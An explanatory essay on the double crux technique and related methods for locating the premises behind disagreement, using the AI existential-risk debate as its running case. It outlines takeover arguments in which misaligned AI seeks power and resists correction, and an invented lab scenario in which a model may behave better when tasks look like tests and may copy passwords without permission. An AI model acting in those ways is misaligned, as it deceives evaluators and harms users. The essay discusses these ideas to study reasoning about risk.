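# Double crux and other methods for finding the premises behind disagreement about AI risk

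## What is the dispute over AI risk, and what would it mean to find its source?

Double crux is a conversation technique for two people who disagree. They look for one underlying belief that they also disagree about and that both their conclusions depend on. If they find it, they can argue about that belief instead of their conclusions or, better, check it. The technique comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that tests and teaches methods of clearer thinking. According to CFAR's *Mission* page, Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded the organisation in 2012, and it ran about 60 workshops up to early 2020, each four and a half days long. In its full 2016 account of double crux, CFAR named existential risk as one of the complicated subjects it hoped the technique would help with.

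AI risk was a natural subject for double crux, because the technique and the worry about AI developed in the same community. LessWrong, where CFAR cross-posted its account of the technique, is an online forum for people who want to reason and decide better. It began with the writings of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, holds that human extinction is the default outcome of building smarter-than-human AI and that development should stop, so it is a party to the dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), by contrast, builds on the work of its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, and develops forecasting methods for high-stakes decisions, according to its *About FRI* page.

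In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study that people with opposing views carry out together. It reports that, at the end, the median member of the worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, about 170 times the median sceptic's 0.12%. The study defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

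### The argument in four premises

The core of the case for worry fits into four premises:

1. People build very capable AI, better than the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.
2. Some of this AI pursues goals that nobody intended.
3. It can overpower human resistance.
4. Society fails to correct the problem in time.

Anyone who accepts all four expects a catastrophe, but firmly rejecting even one is enough to reject this version of the worry.

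The second premise concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that a misaligned system that makes plans could do much more harm than most faulty software. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans well and understands its situation has a reason to gain power and keep it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist cleanup, whereas a planning system outside human control would work against the people trying to stop it.

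Carlsmith thinks some worry about building AI more intelligent than humans is warranted, but that a popular analogy with chimpanzees does not establish it. According to the analogy, humans now control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so humans should hesitate before building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith replies that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that humans will shape the AI they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

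Carlsmith uses six premises, with 2070 as the deadline. The premises are that (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build AI of the relevant kind; (2) there are strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage (he suggests more than a trillion dollars' worth); (5) this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and combines these into one estimate of the risk of catastrophe. His estimate was about 5% in April 2021 and more than 10% by May 2022.

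The four-premise outline merges Carlsmith's first two premises, merges his third and fourth, and splits his fifth into separate questions about AI's strength and society's response. It has no counterpart to his sixth. This omission matters when comparing probability estimates, because two people who expect the same future can report very different probabilities. If humanity lived on in comfort but had permanently lost control of its future, Carlsmith could count that as an existential catastrophe. FRI's study would not, because its questions were about extinction and collapse.

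Other writers divide the argument differently. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) need only two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity, and they sort the futures in which humanity survives by which premise fails. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) regroups Carlsmith's premises into a longer set of claims, including that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. How the argument is divided affects how much people can learn about why they disagree. The second premise in *AI Survival Stories* covers everything from unintended goals to failed correction, so two people who find that they disagree about it still know little about why.

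The outline also misses one version of the worry. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an open AI takeover with the "accumulative hypothesis", in which many smaller harms from AI slowly weaken economic and political structures until a triggering event brings irreversible collapse. This could happen without a superintelligent machine defeating anyone, so a person who fears it could give up the third premise and remain just as worried.

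### Words for the parts of a disagreement

To introduce the vocabulary, suppose Ana and Ben are going to a wedding in another town. Ben wants to take the train and Ana wants to drive.

A *credence* is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. Ana's credence that the drive will take less than two hours is 90%. The forecasts of 20% and 0.12% are credences too, but you can't tell from a single percentage how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a die on which one face certainly bears a star and three others might. Someone who counts only the certain face will put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, and someone who counts every possible face will put it at 4/6. The answers differ because of ignorance about the die, and CSET argues that ignorance is also the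 main form of uncertainty in AI risk.

A *consideration* is anything that raises or lowers a person's credence in a claim, whether or not it would change their conclusion on its own. For example, when Ben mentions that the train has a café, Ana agrees that this favours the train but still wants to drive.

A *crux* is a belief that a person could not give up without also giving up the conclusion under dispute. Ana wants to drive because she believes that no train runs home after midnight. If one did, she would happily leave the car behind. People in an argument often present considerations as cruxes when they are not. Pablo, in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Yudkowsky's phrase "true rejection" to explain that the objection a critic raises is often not their real reason, so a complete answer to it would not change their mind. If Ana had complained about the price of the ticket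 instead, she would still have wanted to drive after Ben offered to pay for it.

A *double crux* is a crux that two people share and disagree about, so that settling it would change one side's conclusion. The term also refers to the technique of searching for one. Suppose Ben is sure that a train leaves at half past midnight, and would drive if it did not. Finding out whether the train runs will then change one person's mind. CFAR writes A for the disputed conclusion and B for the crux. Both people accept "if B, then A" and "if not B, then not A", so their remaining disagreement is about B. CFAR counts reaching this point as progress even before anyone has settled B, because the two now agree about what the answer depends on.

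A *load-bearing premise* is weaker than a crux. A change in it would shift a person's conclusion substantially, even if it would not reverse it. Ana hears about roadworks, and her credence that the drive will take less than two hours drops from 90% to 50%. Driving now seems slightly better rather than clearly better, so she still drives. *Crux*, a short LessWrong entry by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm, applies the word "crux" to any belief whose loss would change one's mind "a lot", which includes load-bearing premises. FRI uses the word more loosely still, for a forecasting question whose answer would shift someone's probability of catastrophe. The stricter sense is worth keeping for AI risk because a person whose probability of catastrophe falls from 20% to 5% has changed their mind a great deal but may still support the same policies.

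A *worldview* is the set of background assumptions a person uses to judge which evidence and arguments count. Ben shows Ana the timetable, which lists the 00:30 train. Ana has often waited for trains that never came, so she considers a timetable poor evidence that a train will run. Ben grew up with punctual railways and considers it excellent evidence. Finding their double crux has not helped, because they disagree about what would settle it. In the AI dispute, assumptions about how fast the world usually changes, or how far to trust a long theoretical argument, can have the same effect.

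Worldviews are also hard to put into the form that double crux needs. According to the LessWrong post *training regime day 9 double crux*, people often hold a belief because their whole model of a situation implies it, rather than because of strong arguments. They can call the model itself the crux, in the form "my model captures the relevant factors", but nobody can check that claim by looking up a fact.

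### What a search for the source might be looking for

People who say they want to find the source of a disagreement may want any of three things, and achieving one does not guarantee the others.

People looking for the source of the dispute may want a premise that would reverse a conclusion. This is the aim of double crux as CFAR first described it. The method suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI companies should stop training more capable systems, better than it suits probabilities. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and someone who puts it at 0.12% are not giving opposite answers, and both may think the risk is too high. One of FRI's sceptics said that the sceptics regarded even a 1% risk as high.

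They may want a premise that accounts for much of a numerical gap. Whether one exists depends on how the disagreement is spread across the premises. In an invented example, two people give each of the four premises a credence, assuming the earlier premises hold, and their credences multiply to 20% and 0.12%. They might agree on the first three, at 67% each, and disagree only on the fourth, where one says 67% and the other 0.4%. Settling the fourth premise would then remove the whole gap. But the same totals also result if one person says 67% for every premise and the other says about 19% for every premise. In that case, four moderate differences, each a factor of 3.6, multiply to a factor of about 170, and no single premise accounts for much of the gap.

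Even the share of the gap due to one premise is ambiguous in this second case, because it depends on who changes their estimate. If the worried person adopts the sceptic's figure for one premise, their overall estimate falls from 20% to 5.6%, which closes almost three quarters of the gap in percentage points. If the sceptic adopts the worried person's figure instead, their overall estimate rises from 0.12% to 0.43%, which closes less than 2% of the gap. Anyone who claims that a premise "explains" a given share of the disagreement therefore has to say whose estimate would change.

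Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at FRI draw a related distinction in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. A question's "value of information" is how much its answer would change one person's belief, on average over the possible answers. Its "value of discrimination" is how much the answer would change the difference between two people's beliefs, averaged in the same way. A question can score high on the first measure and low on the second, because an answer that makes both people more worried by the same amount informs each of them but leaves them as far apart as before.

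Or they may want to understand how the other side reasons. Ben could learn why Ana distrusts timetables, explain it to a friend in terms she would accept, and still take the train. Some evidence suggests that structured disagreement leads to this sort of result at least as often as to a change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had worked on joint studies with their opponents. About 34% reported that the work had shifted their own or their adversary's beliefs, and 24% that it had not. Another 41% or so gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated, for instance that each theory had evolved a little, or that they now knew when each side's intuition held. These are participants' own recollections, and people have reasons to remember a long collaboration as worthwhile.

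Understanding is the easiest of the three to claim without having it, so it needs a test. FRI asked participants to summarise the other group's arguments and judged that both groups did so well. The sceptics had spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group had spent a median of 31. The median forecast had started at 0.10% among the sceptics and 25% in the worried group, and many participants said that any changes in their forecasts did not come from the arguments they had heard.

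## How is a double crux carried out?

### Where the technique came from

CFAR's instructors developed double crux for its workshops. Duncan Sabien, then one of the instructors, wrote the 2016 public account and described the method as unfinished. The core idea was fairly settled, but he and colleagues including Julia Galef, Anna Salamon and Eli Tyre were still experimenting with how to do it. The account's five-step procedure came from the handbook for workshop participants, who also had an hour-long lecture and several exercises. CFAR warned that the procedure had gaps without them.

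In *Participant Handbook*, Sabien (2021) sorts CFAR's classes into five levels of confidence. In the chapter *Double Crux*, Sabien gives the technique the lowest label, "preliminary/tentative", which covers new theories and untested conjectures, and notes that nobody had formally studied it yet. Claims about how well double crux works therefore rest on what instructors and participants have observed.

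Tyre, who says he has taught double crux more than anyone else at CFAR, was the main developer of a preparatory class called "Finding Cruxes". The class taught participants practical ways to examine the structure of their own beliefs before comparing them with someone else's. No write-up of it existed when Sabien's chapter went online.

### The five steps

The procedure starts when two people *find a disagreement*. One may accept a claim that the other rejects, or they may give it different credences, such as 60% and 90%. In CFAR's main example, one person thinks middle school students should wear uniforms and the other thinks they should not.

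Next they *operationalise* the disagreement, which means restating it so that an observation could settle it. They define their terms, pick a specific case and, where possible, ask what to do rather than which is better. For example, it is easier to decide whether Steve should have said hello when he got off the lift yesterday than whether he should be more sociable. In the school example, "uniforms make students feel better about themselves" is only a start, because they still have to work out what they would see in a school where it was true.

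Some disagreements disappear at this stage because the two people meant different things by the same words. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but he discovered that they meant probabilities ranging from 20% to 80%.

Then they *seek cruxes*. Each person lists their own before hearing the other's, so that neither adopts the other's way of seeing the question. They then compare lists and look for a belief that matters to both but that they disagree about. They can also search together, by giving a reason aloud and saying what would make them abandon it. A person who cannot say why they hold a belief may find it easier to make a prediction. For example, a supporter of school uniforms might have no argument ready but be able to describe the better school they expect, which would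 show what they think uniforms do.

Suppose the supporter says that uniforms reduce class distinctions, because rich and poor students can no longer judge one another by their clothes. The opponent thinks this is wishful thinking. If the supporter would stop supporting uniforms on learning that they don't have this effect, and the opponent would accept them on learning that they do, the two have found a double crux.

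CFAR calls the next step *resonating*. Each person imagines learning that the crux is true, then that it is false, and notices whether their conclusion changes. CFAR gives the example of someone who says that uniforms would halve bullying, hears how that sounds, and falls back on the vaguer claim that they might reduce overt bullying. The step guards against reasons that people offer sincerely but that their conclusions don't depend on. Sabien describes someone who supports dress codes because they believe the codes reduce distraction and weaken class divisions. If good evidence showed that dress codes do neither, the supporter might give them up, or might discover another reason that they had never stated. Imagining the evidence can bring out that reason before anyone spends months on research.

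Finally, they *repeat* the process. A claim about class distinctions is still hard to check, so they keep looking for deeper cruxes until they reach one they can look up or test. CFAR recommends writing down each statement so that both people discuss the same wording.

### What the two people need to bring

CFAR lists four prerequisites for a double crux. The first is humility, the ability to think that you might be the one who is wrong. The second is good faith, meaning you assume that the other person's experiences would have led you to roughly the same beliefs. Both people also need to believe that the question has an answer, even if nobody could find it in practice, as with the number of grasshoppers alive now. Finally, they need to be curious about the truth, or at least about how the other person sees things.

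Sabien defends assuming good faith by analogy with a bag of marbles, 70% black and 30% white. Someone who always guesses black will be wrong about 30% of the time, while someone who randomly guesses black 70% of the time and white 30% will be wrong about 42% of the time. Likewise, if most people mean well, you will misjudge the fewest people by assuming that everyone does. Sabien makes an exception for clear evidence against a particular person. The argument treats all misjudgements as equally bad, so it is weaker where trusting a dishonest person does much more damage than doubting an honest one.

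The belief that there is an answer is harder to defend for questions about what people should do. Two parents could agree about every effect of uniforms and still disagree because one cares more about equality and the other about self-expression. Tyre argues in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics* that disagreements rarely come down to fundamental values, and that some evidence could often change a value that seems fundamental, though he does not claim this of every value.

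CFAR distinguishes a strong version of double crux, in which both people know the method and agree to use it, from a weak version, in which only one does. The weak version is delicate because someone who is already angry may hear a proposal to discuss the underlying reasons for their beliefs as a trap. CFAR advises approaching the other person with the question "What do you see that I don't?" and going first in admitting doubts and saying what would prove you wrong. Tyre, who is less strict about prerequisites, thinks that good faith and a wish for the truth make the conversation much easier but aren't necessary, and that defensive or emotional people can still have a productive double crux if someone has the skill to handle it.

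### Why finding the crux counts as progress

Two people can agree on what the answer depends on before they know the answer, as Ana and Ben did with their late train. Sabien makes that agreement the aim of the procedure. It counts as progress because in ordinary arguments, someone who wants to win has a reason to hide what their position depends on, perhaps by burying the one reason that matters in a long list. Their opponent then has to guess, and may spend ten minutes proving a point that couldn't have changed anyone's mind. Each person knows their own beliefs far better than their opponent does, so both save effort by saying what those beliefs depend on. The crux should also be more concrete than the original dispute. For example, research can more directly address whether dress codes help students concentrate than whether schools ought to have them.

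A crux can be useless even if both people agree on it. A participant in one of Tyre's training sessions, commenting on *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, described a disagreement over whether advertising does more harm than good. The two people's double crux was how bad the harmful parts of advertising are. Each would have changed their mind about advertising if they had changed their mind about that, so the crux was valid, but it brought them no closer to anything they could check. The participant felt that they had only restated the original question.

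The two people may also know too little to find a good crux. One reader of Sabien's chapter described people practising the method on a question much like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, though none of them had studied medicine. The reader thought they should have opened a textbook instead of searching their existing beliefs for something testable.

### How the practice changed

Tyre came to reject the five steps as a way of steering a conversation. He regards them as an early attempt to describe useful moves, and thinks finding a double crux is much more complicated in practice. Listing cruxes in advance can be useful, but in Tyre's experience a double crux more often appears when someone hears the other person's point and asks whether it is a crux for them too.

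Tyre (2020), in *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, builds a simpler procedure around that question, with a third person as facilitator. In his deliberately silly example, Barbra thinks nobody should drink tea and Alex thinks more people should. Barbra says that tea causes cancer. The facilitator then does four things:

1. repeats the point back to Barbra, to check that they have understood it;
2. asks Barbra whether she would be fine with tea if it did not cause cancer (she would);
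3. asks Alex whether tea causes cancer (he thinks the idea is crazy);
4. asks Alex whether he would turn against tea if it did cause cancer (he would).

Each of these can take fifteen minutes in a real conversation, because people tend to talk for several paragraphs before anyone can state their point in a sentence. Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours for a serious disagreement. Most of that time goes to translating what one person means into terms the other can use, and dealing with defensiveness.

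People often struggle to say what they would think if they were wrong. Tyre recounts asking someone whether they would see the Black Lives Matter protests differently if the movement's leaders were mistaken about how to bring about change. The conversation drifted from the question twice. When Tyre pointed this out, the two worked out that the other person valued the protests partly as an expression of pain, and thought people should be free to voice that pain whether or not it achieved anything, so the leaders' strategy was not a crux. The person had been reluctant to answer because a plain yes or no would have seemed to concede something they did not believe.

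Tyre has also said that he uses one-sided questioning to draw out another person's reasoning much more often than he runs a symmetric double crux, partly because the other person doesn't need to know any method. A single crux, a belief that would change one person's mind but not the other's, can also move a conversation forward. People can look for one alone, too. The LessWrong post *Finding cruxes help reality punch you in the face* recommends spending a minute or two before an hour's work thinking about what would show that the hour would be better spent on something else.

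Gregory Lewis, a critic of double crux, credits nearly all of its benefit to the habits around it, such as paraphrasing, being specific and staying open to change, rather than to the search for a shared crux. Tyre partly agrees, and spends most of his training sessions on those habits. He attributes about 60% of the power of double crux to being specific, and thinks the most important thing CFAR's class does is spread the word "crux", which gives people a quick way to say whether a point would change their mind. He thinks most participants don't learn to find double cruxes from the class itself, which lasts about an hour. But he disagrees with the suggestion that people should look only for their own cruxes. He says it is "like magic" to follow a chain of double cruxes down to a question that the two people can resolve, then work back up and find that he has changed his mind about the original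 dispute. These are the impressions of an experienced teacher, who has had more opportunity than most to see the method work, but also to grow attached to it.

### An invented example about releasing an AI model

General searches found no public transcript of a formal double crux about AI risk, though one may exist. LessWrong announced a live session for August 2020, *Double Crux with Buck Shlegeris and Oliver Habryka*. The two LessWrong writers were to talk for up to two hours, with Tyre as facilitator, about whether AI would take off slowly (its abilities growing gradually) or quickly (its abilities leaping ahead in a short time). Hannah Tookey has advertised a meetup game that pairs people who disagree on questions such as whether AI safety should come before other causes, and asks them to find each other's cruxes. Researchers have published many recorded debates about AI risk, but none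 of the most prominent is known to have followed the formal procedure.

The following example is therefore invented. It meets Tyre's ideal conditions, in which two people have strong intuitions about a real decision that they have to make together. Ruth and Karim work at an AI lab that plans to release a new model in three weeks, and their director has asked them for a joint recommendation.

**Find a disagreement.** Ruth wants to delay the release. Karim wants to go ahead.

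**Operationalise it.** Karim assumes that "delay" means shelving the model until someone proves it safe, which he thinks could take for ever. Ruth means three more months of testing. Karim dislikes this much less but still opposes it, so they write on the whiteboard: "The lab should hold back the release for three months."

**Seek cruxes.** They spend ten minutes separately listing possible cruxes, and both mention a rival company. Karim writes that the rival will release an equally capable model within a month, so a delay would protect nobody. Ruth writes that the rival is at least a year behind, so the lab has time to wait. Each says they would change their mind if the other were right about the rival. This looks like a double crux, and they could probably learn more about the rival's plans with a few phone calls.

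**Ruth and Karim imagine each answer before they call anyone.** Ruth pictures the rival's model going on sale next week. She expects this to remove her reason for delay, but she would still worry that nobody knows how their own model behaves when it isn't being tested. Karim pictures the rival falling a year behind. He would feel less hurried, but he would still see no point in waiting three months for tests that he expects to find nothing. The rival's plans matter to both of them but aren't a crux for either. Phone calls would have shown who was right about the rival, but Ruth and Karim would still have disagreed about the release.

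Both of their hesitations were about testing, so they repeat the process with a new statement: "Three more months of testing would uncover dangerous behaviour that the first tests missed." Ruth believes it and Karim doesn't. Karim imagines it is true and finds he would want the delay, whatever the rival did. Ruth imagines it is false and finds she would release the model. They now have a double crux, but the obvious way to settle it is to test the model for three months, which is the delay they are arguing about.

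Ruth and Karim look for a crux beneath their disagreement about whether more testing would find anything. Ruth expects it would because she suspects the model behaves better when a task looks like a test. Karim thinks it behaves the same everywhere. If Ruth is right, they can learn little from the clean results of the first round, and Karim agrees the lab would need the extra months. If Karim is right, Ruth has no particular reason to expect more testing to find anything.

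To make this checkable, they choose one kind of bad behaviour, copying a customer's password without permission. The model never did this in the first round. The safety team could rewrite 200 tasks from that round to look like ordinary customer work and run them again. If the model copies a password without permission even once, Ruth and Karim will recommend the delay. Otherwise, they will recommend the release.

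Karim imagines reading the record of a task in which the model copies a password, and he knows he would not sign off on the release. Ruth imagines 200 clean results and is still uneasy. If the model copied a password once in every 500 tasks on average, it would have about a two-in-three chance of never doing so in 200. She asks for 2,000 tasks, which would cut that chance to about 2%. Karim agrees, since the larger test would take only four days.

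Ruth still expects the test to catch the model, and Karim still expects it to find nothing. When the results arrive, they will have to work back up the chain and see whether the person who was wrong changes their recommendation. Sabien accepts that two people can check a crux properly and one of them can still find that their original belief has not changed.

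## When does a disagreement have a double crux, and how often is one found?

Ruth and Karim are fictional, and their story was written so that they would reach a double crux. Two real people could follow every step of the procedure and fail because their disagreement has no double crux. In a 2017 critique on LessWrong, Gregory Lewis argued that this is usually the case when reasonable people disagree about a difficult question. Tyre, Sabien and others from CFAR replied in the comments and posted some of their evidence from workshops there.

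### Why double cruxes may be rare

Lewis argues that people's views on difficult questions usually rest on many considerations. In his example, two people argue about whether the suffering in the world is evidence against the existence of God. If Lewis became convinced that suffering wasn't evidence against God, he would expect to remain fairly sceptical for other reasons. A believer who became convinced that it was might decide that the rest of the evidence still favoured God.

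Several considerations can together change someone's mind without any one of them being a crux. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a claim odds of 1 to 8, or about 11%, and then finds six independent considerations that each double the odds. Together they multiply the odds by 64, which brings them to 8 to 1, or 89%. If one consideration turns out to be worthless, the odds fall to 4 to 1, and the person is still 80% confident. Losing a second leaves them at 67%, and losing a third leaves them at 50%, which is undecided rather than opposed.

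Even when both people have cruxes, the cruxes may differ. Lewis and the researcher Carl Shulman had bet money on whether MIRI was doing good research. Lewis expected losing the bet to change his mind substantially. But he thought Shulman could lose and still have a generally favourable view of MIRI, because Shulman's opinion might depend on something else.

People may also agree that a consideration supports a view but disagree about how strongly. A convinced atheist and a hesitant one can both think that suffering counts against God's existence, though only the first finds it overwhelming evidence. Lewis thinks such differences often matter more than whether someone's confidence is just above or just below 50%. Going from 51% to near certainty is a much bigger change than going from 49% to 51%, even though only the latter counts as changing sides.

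CFAR's account allows for this, since two people can look for a crux behind different credences. The disputed belief would be "atheism is almost certain", and the crux would be "the argument from suffering is overwhelming". Lewis replies that phrases like "almost certain" are too vague for two people to agree on whether one of them has changed their mind. If any change in credence counts as changing one's mind, every consideration becomes a crux and the term is no longer useful.

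He also suspects that well-informed people often agree fairly closely about the evidence they share but differ because of their priors, the credences they had before considering it. Priors come from experience and intuition that are hard to explain in conversation. Sabien lists Aumann's agreement theorem among the concepts behind double crux. Roughly, under this theorem, two rational people must have the same credence if they started with the same priors and their current credences are common knowledge between them. If Lewis is right, well-informed people who disagree often started with different priors, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

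Lewis looked for double cruxes in two published conversations that supporters had offered as examples. In one, Constantin and Salvatier disagreed about the value of the rationalist community's intellectual work, and spent much of their time discussing whether Salvatier's own project was making progress. Lewis could not see how answering that question would settle the disagreement for either of them. One good project might not be enough to impress Constantin, and Salvatier could decide that his project had failed but that the community would help him with the next one.

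Lewis argues that finding a crux should worry people. If careful thinkers usually have many reasons for their views on a controversial subject, someone whose view depends on one uncertain belief may be giving that belief too much weight. Two people who both overrate the same consideration could settle it, agree, and end up more confident in a badly supported conclusion. Lewis would rather they first checked whether experts also think the question depends on it. Sabien partly agreed, and expected that people who already tried hard to weigh many considerations would get less from double crux than the average workshop participant. In the double cruxes another commenter had watched, however, people began with rigid positions and described a more complicated set of reasons once they started.

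The warning is also less persuasive when an argument needs all of its premises. Someone who fears an AI takeover because they accept all four premises of the case for worry should treat each one as a crux, and doing so is a sign that they understand their own argument.

### A test for whether a crux is real

Lewis proposed a way to check whether people who report cruxes have found them. He calls the conclusion B and the crux C, where CFAR uses A and B. If C is a crux, then giving up C means giving up B, or "if not C, then not B". This is logically the same as "if B, then C". C is therefore true in every situation where B is true, and it may also be true in some situations where B is false. So C must be at least as probable as B:

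P(C) ≥ P(B)

Suppose someone is 90% sure that raising taxes would be bad, but only 60% sure of their crux, which is that it would cause a recession. By their own account, raising taxes would not be bad if it didn't cause a recession, so they can't consistently be more than 60% sure that it would be bad. If they name several cruxes, they can't be surer of the conclusion than of the least probable crux, and they should usually be a good deal less sure, because every crux has to hold.

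An ordinary consideration sets no such limit. Someone might be 70% sure of C, and think B is 93% likely if C is true and 80% likely if it is false. Their overall credence in B is then 89%, well above their credence in C. Nothing is wrong with their reasoning, but C isn't a crux for them, because they would still think B likely if C were false.

Lewis proposed a test and offered to bet on the result. CFAR could choose any group of careful thinkers who knew how to look for cruxes, then ask them for cruxes behind some of their beliefs and how probable they thought each belief and each crux was. He predicted that more than a quarter of the cases would break the rule, and offered 5 to 1 odds in the other side's favour. He thought most people who say "crux" mean a strong consideration.

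Lewis's rule assumes that B is impossible without C, which is stricter than what people usually mean when they say they would change their minds. Someone might be 60% sure of C, certain of B if C is true, and 40% confident in B if C is false. Their credence in B is then 76%. Learning that C is false would lower it to 40%, so they would go from believing B to doubting it, which makes C a crux in the everyday sense. But they break Lewis's rule without making any mistake, because their credence in B is higher than their credence in C. Lewis could therefore win his bet even if everyone in the group had found beliefs that would change their minds. It would be fairer to also ask each person how probable B would be if C were false.

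### Ranking considerations instead

Lewis thinks a better method already exists, and bases it on how he has seen very able philosophers disagree. They:

1. notice that their credences in some claim differ considerably;
2. each offer the considerations that seem to them strongest;
3. rank these by how far each would move someone's credence, allowing for how much they disagree about it and how firmly they hold their views;
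4. discuss them in order, moving on when the next one looks more promising.

Two people can discuss a disagreement without finding a consideration that matters to both, by taking turns on what matters more to each. For example, a believer and an atheist could spend half an hour on whether free will explains suffering, which matters more to the believer, and then half an hour on whether morality needs God, which might matter more to the atheist.

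The ranking can even lead Lewis's philosophers to pass over a double crux. A utilitarian judges actions by their consequences, whereas a deontologist thinks some actions are wrong whatever their consequences. This may lead them to disagree about euthanasia, and each might change their mind about it if they adopted the other's theory. But neither is likely to abandon their theory in one conversation, so they discuss something else on which one of them might change their mind. When someone turns out not to know an important part of the subject, Lewis often prefers to stop talking and read about it.

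Sabien thought this procedure was about 85% the same as double crux, but Lewis put the overlap at 25%. Another commenter suggested treating cruxes as a matter of degree. If you have twelve reasons for ordering pizza and none is decisive, you can still ask which one affects your view most and whether your friend disagrees about it. Lewis thought this was sensible but no longer double crux, because changing someone's mind about that reason might not change their conclusion.

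Ranking has an advantage for AI risk because it works with probabilities. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% can ask what would bring it down to 5%, even if nothing would bring it down to 0.12%. FRI's value of information expresses the same idea numerically. But Lewis's evidence for his method is no better than CFAR's for double crux. It consists of his impressions of people he admires, and he later added that the pattern may appear only among the very best philosophers.

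### Double crux in probabilities

Simple algebra shows the conditions a disagreement must meet to have a double crux. The formula and examples here are illustrations and do not come from Lewis or CFAR.

For each person, let c be the probability that C is true. Let a be the probability they would give B if they learned that C was true, and b the probability they would give B if they learned that C was false. Their current credence in B is then:

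P(B) = ca + (1 − c)b

Number the two people 1 and 2, and write a bar over a letter for the average of their two values. The gap between their credences in B is:

(c₁ − c₂)(ā − b̄) + c̄(a₁ − a₂) + (1 − c̄)(b₁ − b₂)

The first term is their disagreement about C, multiplied by how much C matters to B. The second comes from what they would still disagree about if C were true, and the third from what they would still disagree about if C were false.

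In a pure double crux, only the first term is left. Suppose one person gives C a probability of 95% and the other gives it 5%, but both would give B 90% if C were true and 5% if it were false. Their credences in B are then 86% and 9%. Once they find out whether C is true, they agree on B.

Now suppose both give C a probability of 50%. The first person would give B 90% if C were true and 80% if it were false. The second would give B 10% and 5%. Their credences in B are then 85% and 7.5%, similar to those of the first pair, but settling C would barely help resolve their disagreement.

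| | Pure double crux | Agreement about C |
|---|---|---|
| Credences in B now | 86% and 9% | 85% and 7.5% |
| If C proves true | 90% and 90% | 90% and 10% |
| If C proves false | 5% and 5% | 80% and 5% |

The overall credences alone are not enough to distinguish these two disagreements. Asking each person whether C is true would help, but they might disagree completely about C and find that it has no effect on B, as Ana and Ben might disagree about whether the train's café sells good coffee. A double crux therefore requires two people who disagree about C but agree on what it would mean for B.

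If two people give C the same probability, learning whether C is true can't be expected to bring them closer. With c the same for both, the formula reduces to c(a₁ − a₂) + (1 − c)(b₁ − b₂). The current gap is a weighted average of the two gaps they might have later, and the weights are the chances of each answer. One answer can narrow the gap only if the other widens it. If the same person would give the higher probability after either answer, the expected gap equals the current one. In the second example, it is 77.5 percentage points before and after.

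If one person would have the higher credence in B when C is true and the other when C is false, the two possible gaps have opposite signs and partly cancel in the formula. The people would still disagree by the full size of whichever gap occurs, so the expected gap is larger than the current one. For example, two people might both give B 50% today and give C a 50% chance. If learning that C is true would raise the first person's credence in B to 90% and lower the second's to 10%, and learning that C is false would do the reverse, either answer will leave them 80 points apart.

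The main argument for AI risk tends to produce a one-sided crux. A reader of CFAR's handbook pointed out that if someone's conclusion depends on several premises, an opponent can reject it for any of several reasons. Refuting one premise is then enough to change the first person's mind, but the opponent can give up one objection and still have others.

The worried person in the earlier example gives each of the four premises 67%, and the sceptic gives each about 19%. If they learn that one premise is false, both their probabilities of catastrophe fall to zero and this part of the dispute is over. If they learn that it is true, the worried person's probability rises from 20% to 30%, but the sceptic's rises only from 0.12% to about 0.6%. They are then further apart in percentage points, because the sceptic still doubts the other three premises. The premise was a crux for the worried person,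 but the sceptic would have to give up several objections before coming close to agreement.

### Reasons that share a hidden assumption

Tyre broadly accepted the critique but thought Lewis underestimated how often a dispute comes down to one belief. In his deliberately simple example, he has many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks, school experiments and his general trust in science. If he discovered that he was on the moon, all of these reasons would stop mattering at once. The textbooks would still be right about the Earth, but their figure wouldn't apply to objects falling around him.

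The earlier example assumed that the six considerations were independent. If all six depend on one assumption, a person who stops believing it falls from 89% back to 11%. That assumption is a crux even though none of the six considerations is, and both people may leave it unstated because each takes their own version for granted. In Tyre's terms, they disagree less about the evidence than about which evidence matters, as if one thought they were on the moon and the other thought they were on Earth.

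He suggests that one sign of a hidden crux is surprise at something the other person takes for granted. For example, two people were arguing about open borders when one learned that the other expected opening them to cause almost no increase in immigration. They looked up some statistics, made a rough estimate and settled that question, which was a double crux for them.

Another sign is that someone accepts your best arguments but doesn't change their mind. In a case that Tyre partly fictionalised, a person agreed that climate change would do terrible damage but saw little point in cutting emissions. They turned out to think the situation was already so bad that only geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) could help, so more evidence of damage would have strengthened their view.

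Lewis's list of separate reasons doesn't prove that each supports his view independently, because they may share a hidden assumption. The moon example doesn't show how often this happens. Tyre thinks it is most common when two people with similar goals are deciding what to do, a much easier setting than a long public dispute about AI. A hidden assumption may also be part of someone's worldview, which is much harder to check than whether they are on the moon.

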